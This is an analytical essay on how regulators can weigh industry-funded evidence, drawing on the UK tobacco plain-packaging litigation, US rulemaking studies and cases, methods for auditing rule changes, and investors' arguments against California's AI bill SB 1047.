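The companies' experts had rejected more than 90 published studies and reports. According to Hammond, six of the experts who reviewed this research accepted no study as relevant and reliable. Jonathan Klick, a law professor BAT had hired to assess the research on plain packs, cited three pieces of it. He and others wanted studies of how much people smoked once packs were plain, which nobody could have carried out before a country introduced plain packs. Hammond also checked the experts' own publications and found none that met the standards they set for others. An expert can reasonably point out that surveys of intentions are weak evidence, but a regulator that required evidence no study could provide would never be able to act.

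### Internal documents

The companies' experts hardly ever referred to what the companies themselves knew. Green thought this mattered a great deal, because a cigarette company has probably studied how packs affect buyers. Imperial, for instance, had applied in 2010 for a patent on a pack that smokers could open with one hand while driving or using a computer.

During the hearing, Green repeatedly asked the companies what research they held. JTI told the High Court that it did no research on minors and had "no interest" in information about their smoking. Green found this remarkable, since most smokers start before they are 18 and the industry needs them to replace customers who quit or die. Philip Morris replied that, as far as its lawyers knew, it had made no "detailed assessment" of how plain packs affected smoking in Australia or would affect it in Britain. It said that it studied how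 its own brands performed and didn't generally study total smoking. Yet it also told the court that the rules would do billions of pounds of damage. The only good reason Green could think of for a company not to study such a threat was fear that its findings would come out in a later case.

This is the inference from silence that Milgrom and Roberts described. Green had good reason to believe the evidence existed, because lawsuits in the United States had forced tobacco companies to release tens of millions of pages of internal papers, many of them about this sort of research.

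BAT complained that officials hadn't obtained all the data behind its experts' reports. Green's answer, a procedural point any regulator can use, was that a company that wants credit for its research should hand over what a reader needs to check it, and can't withhold that material and then complain that nobody checked the research.

### A checklist, and what each test is about

Green borrowed the standard for what counts as verifiable from Britain's competition regulator, which often receives economic models from companies that want to merge. The regulator asks these companies to explain their assumptions clearly enough for non-economists to follow, and to supply the raw data and computer code on request so that its staff can reproduce the results. Because the standard has nothing to do with tobacco, a tobacco company held to it would find it hard to claim that the government has singled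 it out.

The table combines Green's tests with the two from the Bath researchers, relevance and accurate quotation.

| Test | What to ask | Does it concern the evidence or the speaker? | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the study address the question that the rule raises? | Evidence | Policies that nobody has tried yet |
| Accurate quotation | Do the cited studies say what the submission claims? | Evidence | Few cases, but it takes a lot of time |
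| Contrary research | Does the report deal with the main findings against it? | Evidence | Subjects with little research |
| Verification | Can officials get the data and repeat the calculation? | Evidence | Confidential records, unless a trusted third party checks them |
| Peer review | Have outside specialists examined this work, or the studies behind it? | Evidence, though only indirectly | Short consultations |
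| Internal documents | Does the report match what the sponsor found privately? | Both | Sponsors with no relevant documents |
| Expertise | Has the witness worked on this subject? | Speaker | Purely logical or statistical criticisms |
| Independence | Who paid, and could they control the result? | Speaker | Fields where nearly every expert has taken a side |

The internal-documents test belongs in both groups. A contradiction between a report and the sponsor's own files is a fault in the evidence, but a regulator will usually demand the files only if something about the sponsor suggests that they contradict the report.

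Regulators should be careful with the expertise test. Green criticised Klick for having no background in smoking research, but a good statistician can find an error in a smoking study without having run one. Green's much stronger criticism was that Klick had dismissed a large literature while discussing almost none of it, which would apply equally to a famous tobacco researcher who did the same.

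Green listed four failings as the most significant in the companies' consultation evidence: lack of peer review, no comparison with internal documents, neglect of the existing research, and no means of verification. Lack of independence was not among them, so most of the discount the court accepted was for faults in the evidence. The companies' financial stake came in earlier, when officials used it to decide how closely to examine that evidence, much as the FDA uses an investigator's shares under its rules on clinical trials. Green wrote that when a party with a clear interest pays an expert, it becomes more important for the expert to follow good practice.

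The government's criticisms were also easy to confirm. Anyone could check whether a journal had published a report, or whether the word "nicotine" appeared in it, without relying on Hammond. By his count, seven of the nine industry reports he examined contained neither "nicotine" nor "addiction". Green checked Hammond's claims against the court file where he could, and the companies hardly contested them, arguing instead that the standards were the wrong ones. A regulator that expects a lawsuit would do well to put reasons like these first and its suspicions about motive last, or leave them out if it doesn't need them.

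### Why the case survived an appeal

BAT, JTI and Imperial appealed, and in November 2016 three Court of Appeal judges upheld the result in *British American Tobacco v Secretary of State for Health*. They rejected the claim that Green had held the two sides to different standards, but corrected him on two points. He had faulted some of the companies' consultation reports for not following the rules on expert evidence in court, and the judges thought it inappropriate to apply those rules to a consultation. They also said it may have been unrealistic to expect peer review of reports that the companies had to write in a few months, though not of the studies those reports relied on.

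These mistakes could have undermined Green's decision if he had not first taken all the evidence at face value, with no reduction for poor methods. On that basis, he concluded that the government's case was strong enough to justify the rules. He then considered the faults in the companies' evidence, which strengthened his conclusion. The Court of Appeal relied on this approach more than once. The judges wrote that even if the complaint about double standards had been right, it would not have undermined the result.

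Regulators can copy this. If a trade association says that a rule will cost £500 million and officials believe it will cost £200 million, the officials can work out whether the rule is still worthwhile at £500 million. If it is, they can say so, and a court that is unpersuaded by their reasons for doubting the association need not strike down the rule. If the rule is worthwhile only at the lower figure, the decision depends on the discount, and officials should expect a judge to examine it closely.

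The complaint about double standards has some merit, however. BAT pointed out that the government also relied on reports that no journal had reviewed, and that one Australian study was impossible to verify. The appeal judges were satisfied that Green knew this and had weighed it. But his long discussion of research practice went through BAT's experts one by one and did not do the same for the government's. A regulator that fills in the checklist for a company's main studies should also fill it in for its own, and publish both.

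### Article 5.3 and the industry's record

Tobacco regulators have a further reason for caution that others lack. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty with about 180 parties, requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests", in accordance with national law. Nonbinding guidelines on the article advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and to do so openly. They also recommend that governments require information from the companies to be transparent and accurate. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, so it doesn't bind the FDA.

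Nobody in the case could name another treaty that treats a whole industry this way. The companies argued that the article gave the government no right to take their evidence less seriously, and Green partly agreed. He wrote that an industry with a bad record is still entitled to a fair hearing, and that the article calls for vigilance but doesn't make any evidence inadmissible. Courts in Delhi and The Hague had also read the article narrowly. Green treated it as one more reason to examine the companies' evidence closely, and the Court of Appeal found no error in that.

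Governments could agree to such an article because they knew much about how tobacco companies had behaved. From 1998, US lawsuits made millions of the companies' internal documents public. In 1999 the US government sued the main manufacturers under a racketeering law, alleging that they had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public. Judge Gladys Kessler held a nine-month trial with 84 witnesses and upheld most of the allegations in August 2006.

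Her findings bear on how much to trust the industry's testimony. She found that the companies had known for decades how harmful and addictive smoking was while denying it to the public and the government. Their lawyers had told scientists what research to do, vetted research papers, and identified "friendly" scientific witnesses. The lawyers paid these witnesses enormous fees, often hid their ties to the industry, and arranged for documents to be destroyed. The companies also denied marketing to young people, although their files showed that they had researched and targeted them. R.J. Reynolds had noted in a 1984 strategy paper that no more than 5 percent of smokers start after the age of 24.

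Still, Kessler wrote that disbelieving all the industry's witnesses because they were paid by the industry would be as foolish as disbelieving the government's witnesses because they had spent their careers in public health. She judged each witness separately and found that the government's witnesses knew more about the subject.

BAT objected to Green's use of her judgment because the American case covered a different market and an earlier period, and because only one of the companies now in court in London had been a defendant, and the American courts had later released it. The objection has some merit, because it's unfair to judge a company automatically by its competitors' record. But the appeal judges thought it didn't affect Green's essential reasoning. His main concern was that all the companies in front of him were still withholding internal documents from their experts, which he could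 see for himself.

Regulators of other industries can't simply borrow Article 5.3. It depends on internal documents that courts forced the tobacco companies to disclose, a long trial at which the companies could defend themselves, and a pattern of conduct that lasted for decades. An official would need a comparable record before treating chemical or car manufacturers with the same general distrust. Without one, she can still use every test in the table, because none of them depends on the industry's history.

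### Two American agencies that lost

The timing of an agency's reasons matters more in the United States than in Britain. Much of the British government's explanation came after the decision. Hammond's main report for the case was dated September 2015, six months after the rules were made law, and Green was willing to consider evidence up to the date of his judgment. US courts generally uphold a rule only on the reasons the agency gave when issuing it, as the Supreme Court stressed in the State Farm airbag case. An American agency therefore has to put its reasons for a discount in the final rule.

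The FDA lost a tobacco case for a different reason, a lack of evidence for its own side. In 2011 it told companies to cover the top half of the front and back of every cigarette pack with a written warning and a colour picture, such as one of diseased lungs. Five companies sued, arguing that the rule violated their freedom of speech. In *R.J. Reynolds v. FDA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to strike down the pictures.

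The majority asked for substantial evidence that the pictures would reduce smoking. The FDA had research in which people who saw such pictures said they thought more about quitting, but the judges called it speculation to assume that those people would actually quit. In its own analysis, the FDA predicted that the share of Americans who smoke would fall by 0.088 percentage points, or fewer than one person in a thousand, and conceded that this figure was "in general not statistically distinguishable from zero".

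BAT had quoted the same words to the British government in 2012, and Ulucanlar and colleagues counted the quotation as misleading because BAT had left out the first half of the sentence. There, the FDA explained that both of its methods pointed to a fall in smoking and that the uncertainty came from very small data sets. The researchers were right that BAT misrepresented the FDA's view, but the FDA's concession was real and helped to defeat the rule. An official who looked no further than the selective quotation would have missed a serious weakness in the case for graphic warnings.

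Green accepted much the same kind of evidence that the American judges rejected, studies of what people thought and intended. He gave Parliament considerable latitude on a question of public health, while the D.C. Circuit was protecting companies from having to display a message against their will. (The full D.C. Circuit overruled part of the legal reasoning in R.J. Reynolds in 2014, and the FDA adopted new pictures in 2020.) How much a regulator has to prove therefore depends partly on the legal right that its rule affects. But a regulator still needs enough evidence of its own, however justified its doubts about a company's evidence. If the FDA had proved that every tobacco company's submission was worthless, it would still have had only its estimate of 0.088 points.

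In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the ozone case, EPA's reply was the weak point. EPA had a clause that kept the plan legally in force if states dropped out, but the clause didn't address whether the plan's cost calculation would still hold. EPA gave a fuller explanation when it later refused requests to reconsider the rule, but the majority did not consider that explanation because it came too late.

The explanation may well have been good. The four dissenters thought that EPA had based its limits mainly on what pollution controls cost at similar plants across the country, and those costs wouldn't change much if fewer states took part. If so, EPA could have said that in a paragraph of the final rule and attached the figures. The cement makers would then have had to show that the figures were wrong.

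## Checking afterwards whether industry comments changed the rule

Once a rule is final, an auditor from the agency, a legislative committee or a university can check how much the rule changed in response to industry testimony, and whether good evidence supported the changes. An audit comes too late to improve the rule, but it can reveal that officials relied on claims nobody had checked. It also adds to the record that regulators need when the same witnesses testify again.

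### How to audit a finished rule

1. List every difference between the proposed and final text. For each one, ask whether a company would have to behave differently because of it. If not, the agency only edited the wording.
2. Find out who asked for each change. List the requests that the agency refused too, because a list of changes alone shows a group's successes and hides its failures.
3. Record what evidence came with each request and whether the agency checked it.
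4. Record the reason that the agency gave for granting or refusing the request.
5. Look for contacts outside the comment period, especially before the agency published its proposal.

For the second step, the auditor should trace form letters to whoever organised them instead of counting letters. *Public Pressure*, a study of mass comment campaigns, found that 100 organisations had mobilised over 80 percent of public comments. If a nonprofit made the same request as a company, the auditor should also check whether the company funds it, as Bertrand and colleagues did.

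The fourth step is easier if the auditor breaks the agency's published response into pairs of requests and reasons. *DOCKET* (2026), a collection of about 8.3 million comments on US rules, does this for EPA's 2017 renewable fuel standard. Some commenters wanted EPA to move the duty to comply onto companies further down the supply chain. EPA refused, saying that the statute pointed to refineries, importers and blenders, and that petitioners hadn't shown the programme would work better that way. An auditor can check the first reason against the statute and the second against the petitioners' data.

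### An invented example

Suppose an agency limits a solvent in the varnish that furniture factories use. A trade association makes 12 requests and a residents' group makes two. The agency discusses all 14 in the final rule, grants four, and makes one change that nobody requested.

| Change | Who asked | Evidence | Agency's reason | Auditor's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit raised from 20 to 30 grams per litre | Trade association | Summary of tests at six factories | Factories in humid areas can't meet 20 | Weaker; the agency never asked for the full data |
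| Deadline moved from two years to three | Trade association | Suppliers' delivery schedules | Equipment won't arrive in time | Weaker; well supported |
| Air tests every three months, not monthly | Trade association | None | To reduce costs | Weaker; unsupported |
| Leaks repaired within 5 days, not 15 | Residents' group | Full repair records for 40 leaks | Most repairs take a day | Stronger; well supported |
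| New wording for "varnishing area" | Nobody | None | Clarity | No practical effect |

The auditor then reads the agency's log of earlier contacts, which lists 30 meetings with the association and none with residents. A draft from a year before the proposal set the limit at 10 grams, so half of the increase from 10 to 30 happened before the public saw anything. The auditor can use the draft to decide which meeting notes to ask for, though it doesn't prove that the meetings caused the increase.

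### Studies that count changes

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution from 1994 to 2009. Industry sent an average of 35 comments on each rule, and public interest groups sent 2.4. EPA discussed about 22 significant issues per rule and made changes on 13. Of the significant changes, 83 percent weakened the rule. Rules that drew more industry comments tended to have more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56.

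These figures have some weaknesses. EPA generally didn't name the commenters, so the researchers assumed that industry had asked for every weakening change. They couldn't reliably separate large changes from small ones, and their student coders often disagreed, especially about which changes strengthened a rule. Wagner and colleagues also suggest that EPA may propose very strict rules because it expects industry pressure. If so, a weakened rule might be close to what EPA originally wanted.

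Their result agrees with a well-known earlier study, Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), which covered 40 little-noticed rules, ten from each of four agencies. Businesses sent 57 percent of the comments and public interest groups 6 percent. The changes between proposal and final rule tended to favour business, and other commenters had no detectable influence. Golden's 1998 study of eight rules found instead that agencies seldom made major changes, and that those they did make tended to favour supporters of the proposal over its critics. Eight rules are too few to outweigh the later studies, but Golden's findings suggest that the pattern may not hold everywhere.

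Whether a comment changes a rule also depends on what it requests. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* looked at rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. Agencies granted requests to clarify wording more than half the time, but granted requests to change the policy much less often. Comments on a rule's legal basis got the most detailed replies but rarely led to a policy change, so an auditor can't judge a comment's influence by how detailed the agency's reply is.

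### Studies that count citations

Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), the study of 854 federal rules mentioned at the start, found that about two-thirds of citations to comments came with no change in the rule. Tran and colleagues report that agencies were particularly likely to cite and then reject comments from well-resourced groups. Agencies cite such comments partly to prepare for lawsuits, so an agency may cite a company often because it expects the company to sue. On the commenters' side, Holm and Goodwin (2025) describe organised groups that submit massive comments apparently aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits.

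Some researchers still measure responsiveness by citations. Kinnard (2026) did so in *Why Comment?* for comments by members of Congress to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. He concluded that the commission responded more to good comments than to powerful members. Given Love's findings, this may show whose comments get an answer rather than whose comments change a rule.

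Love's finding and that of Wagner and colleagues could both be true of the same rules, though they may seem to contradict each other. In the furniture example, the agency cites 14 requests and grants four, so 71 percent of its citations come with no change. Three of those four changes weaken the rule. The association got a quarter of what it asked for, while the residents got half. The agency therefore refused most of the association's requests, even though most of the changes it made were ones the association wanted.

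### Studies that compare the text

In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) used AI models to split EPA rules into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and to match comments to them. They analysed 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings and found 12,243 proposed obligations in 29 of these. EPA revised 69 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters addressed and 51.5 percent of the rest. Among obligations in the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance, so the overall difference may only mean that rules people argue about change more. EPA revised obligations with at least one opponent about as often as those with at least one supporter.

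Commenters addressed fewer than 6 percent of the obligations. Even if EPA had revised all of those, about nine in ten of its revisions would have been to obligations that no matched comment mentioned. EPA's own technical work, White House review or the threat of a lawsuit might explain many of them. But the study probably missed a lot of industry's testimony. More than half of the comments in EPA's full collection were just an attached file, a format that many organisations use, but attachments made up only 2 percent of the comments that Fan and Yao analysed. Fan and Yao also sorted commenters only into organisations and individuals, so their results can't separate industry from opponents such as environmental groups.

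The study is most useful to an auditor for its test of text-matching software. The software scored how closely the wording of each final obligation resembled the proposal, and classed high scores as mere edits and lower ones as real changes. Fan and Yao then read 150 obligations and judged whether a company would have to act differently. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two readers' agreement with each other was 0.82, but agreement between the software's labels and their joint verdict was only 0.14. Among the obligations that drew the most comments, the software classed 58 as edits and the readers classed 15 that way.

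The furniture rule shows why this happens. Raising the limit from 20 to 30 grams changes only one number, so software would probably score the two versions as nearly identical, even though factories can now use varnish with 50 percent more solvent. The software might score the new definition of "varnishing area" as a major change.

Small choices in how the software matches obligations can also change the result. When Fan and Yao required a matching obligation to be in the same numbered section, the share that counted as substantially modified rose from 27 to 62 percent, because EPA often renumbers its rules. Leahey (2026), in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, compared 954 pairs of proposed and final rules from many agencies and found that only 32 percent of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. Most of the others disappeared,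 whereas in Fan and Yao's study EPA dropped fewer than 2 percent. The agencies and years differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the matching. Leahey acknowledges that his method can count an obligation as gone when the agency has only rewritten it.

Software can find passages that changed, but a person has to read them before anyone draws conclusions about influence.

### What former regulators say

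Topazian and colleagues (2024) surveyed 115 former EPA regulators. According to Tran and colleagues, the regulators said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. The survey can't establish which comments changed a rule, and an official who gave in to political pressure might not admit it. But the answer suggests that industry could win more often without any favouritism, because companies usually have the most data about their own factories. Groups with fewer resources do seem to struggle. In a random sample of 182 rulemakings, *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* found that local community groups and tribal governments were among the organisations least likely to get the policies they asked for.

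### Contacts before the proposal and after the final rule

All these comparisons start from the published proposal, which companies may already have influenced. Wagner and colleagues counted the contacts EPA logged before publishing each of its air-pollution proposals. They found an average of 178 per rule, of which about 170 were with industry, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. EPA's own formal requests for information prompted around half of the industry contacts.

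Agencies have good reasons to talk to companies before proposing a rule. If a final rule differs too much from the proposal, a court can make the agency take comments again, so officials try to get the proposal nearly right. They also need facts about how factories work. An EPA official interviewed by the law professor Cary Coglianese, whose interviews Wagner and colleagues cite, feared writing ridiculous rules "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". A corporate official told Coglianese that their team had spent about nine months writing a 300-page draft regulation, with technical data, and had given it to EPA before the agency really began work. The official thought it had a "tremendous impact". A comparison of the proposed and final rules would miss anything from the draft that EPA had already put in its proposal.

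Industry contacts with an agency before it proposes a rule can be hard to find. In the 1977 cable television case, the D.C. Circuit said that agencies generally don't have to put these communications in a public file. EPA logged many of them anyway, but another agency's empty log could mean that there were no contacts or that they weren't recorded. Wagner and colleagues could count the contacts in EPA's logs but couldn't measure their effect, because they had no earlier draft to compare with the proposal. An auditor should therefore ask for early drafts as well as meeting records.

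A rule can also change after it is final, because companies may sue and then negotiate a settlement in private. Coglianese found that 267 individuals and groups had commented on an EPA rule about wood preserving, but only three groups took part in the lawsuit. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had won some of the provisions they wanted during the rulemaking and did not join the lawsuit, which then weakened those provisions. The auditor should look for later amendments and for new guidance on how the agency will enforce the rule.

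### When a rule that suits industry is evidence of capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry, by its own efforts, has steered regulation away from the public interest and towards itself. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) that a match between a rule and an industry's wishes isn't enough to show capture, because the industry may have been right. An auditor who finds that most changes favoured industry therefore needs further evidence before calling it capture. If EPA had revised its ozone plan to answer the cement makers' warning, an auditor would have counted a change in industry's favour, even though the revision might have improved the plan.

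To show capture, the auditor needs evidence that a different rule would have served the public better, that the agency moved away from that rule towards what industry wanted, and that industry's efforts caused the move. People disagree about the public interest, so the auditor should state her standard, such as the goal in the statute, and let others challenge it.

In the furniture rule, the longer deadline fails this test because the equipment wasn't available, so keeping the earlier deadline would have gained the public little. The higher solvent limit needs more investigation. The auditor could get the full results from the six factories and find out whether the association had left out others that met the 20-gram limit. If it had, the agency weakened the rule on a false premise, but that alone could be an honest mistake. The case for capture would be much stronger if staff had recommended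 asking for the data and a manager had overruled them after meeting the association.

The auditor can also compare how the agency treated similar evidence from each side. The residents supplied full repair records for 40 leaks, while the association supplied only a summary of its tests. If the agency insisted on full records from the residents but not from the association, it applied a double standard. If it asked both sides for the same evidence and industry still won more often because it could afford more studies, paying for independent tests might solve the problem, but greater suspicion of industry wouldn't.

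## What investors have said about rules for frontier AI developers

An auditor can trace a company's comment through an agency's rule because the agency has to consider the comment and, if it is significant, answer it. Most binding US rules for frontier AI developers are statutes, mainly state ones, and legislators have no such duty. They can adopt an investor's suggestion without mentioning it or ignore a good objection without giving a reason. A court can strike down the resulting law as unconstitutional, but not because the legislature failed to respond to an objection.

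Legislators also learn less about who is speaking. The US House requires witnesses to disclose some financial ties, but that rule doesn't cover letters to state senators or the podcasts, websites and social media posts in which investors make much of their case.

### The exchange over SB 1047

One of the most detailed written arguments between investors and a bill's sponsor concerned California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. As it stood that summer, the bill covered AI models that took at least 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. It required developers to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, be able to shut them down, hire an outside auditor, and certify the remaining risks under penalty of perjury. It also let the state's attorney general sue developers who broke the rules.

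In June 2024 Y Combinator, which invests in and trains startups, sent a letter opposing Wiener's bill to the chairs of two Assembly committees, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Wiener answered Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz point by point on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August with a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer. Wiener amended the bill again later that month, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, so nobody could test the predictions about it.

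### What the investors hold

Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that its funds had invested in nearly 100 AI development firms and that clients had committed over $35 billion in capital to them. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that the firm managed $42 billion in assets. The firm cited its holdings as a credential, but in doing so it also disclosed a financial stake. It didn't name the companies or say how much of the money was in AI. A legislator could tell that the firm would lose money if AI startups became less valuable, but not whether any of its companies trained models big enough for the bill to cover.

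An investor's financial interest in a rule depends on which companies the investor has backed. A rule that burdened only the largest developers might help a startup that competes with them and hurt one that builds products on their models.

Y Combinator takes shares in the young companies it trains, so it has small stakes in a very large number of startups. Roughly 140 AI startups signed its letter against the California bill, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. Any signatory it had funded shared its interest, and a legislator would need the list of Y Combinator's investments to count the signatures independent of it. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), which also opposed the bill, is a trade association whose members hold the investments.

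### The main claims

The table sorts what the two firms said about SB 1047.

| Claim | Who made it | Evidence offered | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill would cover startups | Andreessen Horowitz | Startups' fundraising; growth in the computing power used for training | Checkable now; a prediction about later years |
| Developers could go to jail over misuse that they failed to foresee | Y Combinator | The perjury clause | Checkable against the bill and the law of perjury |
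| Developers would leave California | Both | Job figures; companies that had moved | Prediction |
| The bill could amount to a ban on open models | Y Combinator | The shutdown and testing requirements | Prediction that depends on a checkable reading of the bill |
| China would take the lead | Andreessen Horowitz | A news report that Chinese models were catching up | Prediction |
| The law should punish people who misuse AI, not developers | Both | Existing criminal law | Argument |

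### Whether the bill would have covered startups

Wiener insisted that the $100 million threshold left startups out. Andreessen Horowitz called the threshold "largely meaningless", saying that even early-stage AI startups routinely spent more than that on training. As evidence, the firm cited a news article and said that many startups, including several of its own, had raised well over $100 million. But the bill counted the cost of training a single model, and a company that has raised $100 million hasn't necessarily spent it all on one. The firm was well placed to find out how many of its companies had exceeded the threshold, and it could have given the number without naming them. A sceptical reader might infer that the number was small, though the firm may not have asked.

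It had a better point about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to adapt it. The bill also applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, whatever the cost. Wiener mentioned this once in his letter, but elsewhere he wrote that only models costing over $100 million were covered, which wasn't quite accurate.

The firm then misapplied the fine-tuning threshold. It wrote that at least three existing models already exceeded it, and named Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. But those models had used that much computing power for their whole training, and the threshold for training a new model was more than three times higher. Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had reached that higher threshold.

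Andreessen Horowitz also predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year, because the computing power used in training was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, training runs would grow from 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to the threshold of 10²⁶ in about ten months, so it was reasonable to expect some models to cross it soon. But this growth was weaker evidence that the bill would soon cover many startups, because a new model also had to cost $100 million, and a model of a given size can fall back below that figure as computing gets cheaper.

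The firm expected compliance costs to favour big companies, which have "armies of lawyers", over startups. Yet the big companies opposed the bill too. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) quotes letters from Meta and Google warning that it would deter AI development in California. A company can oppose a rule that hurts its rivals more, so their opposition doesn't refute the firm's prediction, but it makes it harder to argue that the bill would have benefited them.

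### Whether developers would have gone to jail or faced new lawsuits

Y Combinator wrote that "AI software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener replied that perjury requires a person to lie knowingly under oath, so an honest mistake about a model's risks couldn't be a crime. Andreessen Horowitz, which sided with Y Combinator, conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. The concession hurt the firm's own case, so it is more convincing than Wiener's statement alone.

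The firm fell back on a narrower claim. It argued that the risks in the certificate were so hard to define that executives would fear prosecution anyway, and that their lawyers would make the certificates useless by listing every conceivable danger. It cited a study of company accounts, which found that beyond a certain point, more disclosure led analysts to make worse decisions. The study is relevant, though a state official who reviews a few certificates a year has less to read than a stock analyst. Wiener's amendments of August 2024 replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one.

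The two sides also disagreed about lawsuits. Wiener said that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, and that SB 1047 added only a narrow power for the attorney general. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users generally prevent negligence claims for "pure economic loss". That reply does not address the catastrophes SB 1047 was about, whose victims may have physical injuries and no contract with the developer. The firm made a stronger case when it listed the bill's new duties and penalties, which included fines of 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

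### Whether developers would have left California

Wiener quoted Y Combinator's warning that companies outside the state would be "free from this burden", which would give developers a reason to move. He replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, even one based elsewhere. Andreessen Horowitz objected that this wasn't in the bill's text. Because courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders, the firm argued, developers could avoid the bill by leaving. If so, Wiener could have fixed the problem by adding the missing language. The firm also argued that the bill put a "tremendous" burden on commerce between states. Lawyers often make alternative arguments, but these two are hard to reconcile, since a law that companies could avoid by moving to Texas would put little burden on business there.

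The firm supported its prediction with figures that anyone can check. California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs since 2022. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Tesla had moved their headquarters to Texas. These figures count against Wiener's claim that San Francisco had come "roaring back", for which he gave no figures. But they are weak evidence about the effect of a safety law, because taxes, housing costs and layoffs also drive companies and jobs away.

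The firm's closest comparison was with the European Union, where Apple and Meta had held back some AI products because of regulation. But Apple was objecting to a competition law, and neither company had moved its developers. Wiener pointed to California's data privacy law, which he said had drawn similar warnings without driving the industry away. His comparison is more useful because it involves the same state and many of the same companies. It would have been stronger if he had quoted the old predictions and compared them with what happened.

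### Open models and China

Y Combinator said that the shutdown and testing requirements could be a "de facto ban" on open-source AI. The developer of an open model publishes it so that other people can download, run and change it, but the developer can't switch off the copies on their computers. A law that required developers to be able to shut down every copy would therefore make open release impossible.

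Wiener answered that the shutdown requirement applied only to models in the developer's control, and that he had amended the bill to make this clear. Andreessen Horowitz said the amended limit covered only copies and modified versions, which the bill called derivatives, and that the original model had to have a shutdown capability regardless. Even on that reading, a developer could release an open model as long as it could turn off its own original. The firm also said the bill contained no specific protection for open models, which depends on what counts as protection. Wiener had pointed to an advisory council and a reserved seat on a supervisory board, which would give open-source developers a voice but wouldn't exempt them from anything.

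The claim about China had the least support. Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". The firm's letter cited a New York Times article saying that China was closing the gap with American AI. The article described a gap closing without SB 1047, so it can't show how much faster the gap would close with a safety law. To support the prediction, the firm would have needed to estimate how many months the bill's tests would add to a model's development. Wiener's July letter didn't mention China, so it didn't answer this claim.

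### Letters that repeat one another

NVCA's letter says that the bill could "stifle innovation, harm California's economy, and undermine America's global leadership in AI". The *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), from a coalition of organisations and individuals, contains almost the same sentence. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, published it two months earlier. One letter may have copied the other, or both may have used the same draft, so a legislator shouldn't count the sentence as two independent warnings.

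NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) reports that more than 4,200 AI startups in California had raised $159 billion since 2020, and that over 850 had raised $31 billion in 2024 alone. The legislature could check these figures, which show how much money investors had at stake but not how much of it the bill would have put at risk. To show this, NVCA would have needed to say how many of the 4,200 startups were training models near the bill's threshold.

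### Investors who supported the bill or said nothing

Andreessen Horowitz claimed that "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem" had concerns about SB 1047. The firm didn't cite a survey, and most investors never took a public position. Their silence is weak evidence of support or opposition, since an investor with no companies near the bill's threshold had little reason to comment.

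At least one prominent investor was on the other side. Fortune (2024) reports that the bill's supporters included organisations funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, so these groups were linked to AI money too. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, dismissed a list of them as "EA just doing EA things", a reference to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk. Tan attacked the groups without addressing their reasons, which is also what investors complain of when critics mention their portfolios.

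### What commenters cite in federal AI dockets

Investors can also write to federal agencies, which have asked for comments on AI many times. Tran and colleagues used software to extract citations from the 2,664 comments in their study. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. The table compares commenters of each type with businesses that wrote comments of the same length.

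| Commenter | Citations, relative to a business |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 |
| Businesses | 1.00 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 |
| Governments | 2.15 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 |
| Universities | 2.40 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited laws and government documents far more often than businesses did. Companies may leave the formal arguments to their associations. If so, the figure for businesses understates how much evidence industry as a whole supplies.

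About half of business comments cited the business's own work. The researchers had expected businesses to do this unusually often, but other commenters did so at similar rates. Of the 779 commenters in that analysis, 38 made 55 percent of the self-citations. These were thirteen civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. When businesses cited their own research papers, 64 percent were preprints, which journals had not yet reviewed, compared with 39 percent for universities.

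Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry overwhelm regulators with information. They limit this finding to comments because they think industry has an enormous advantage in other channels, such as lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress. They also couldn't measure whether any citation influenced an official, since many of the dockets never led to a rule.

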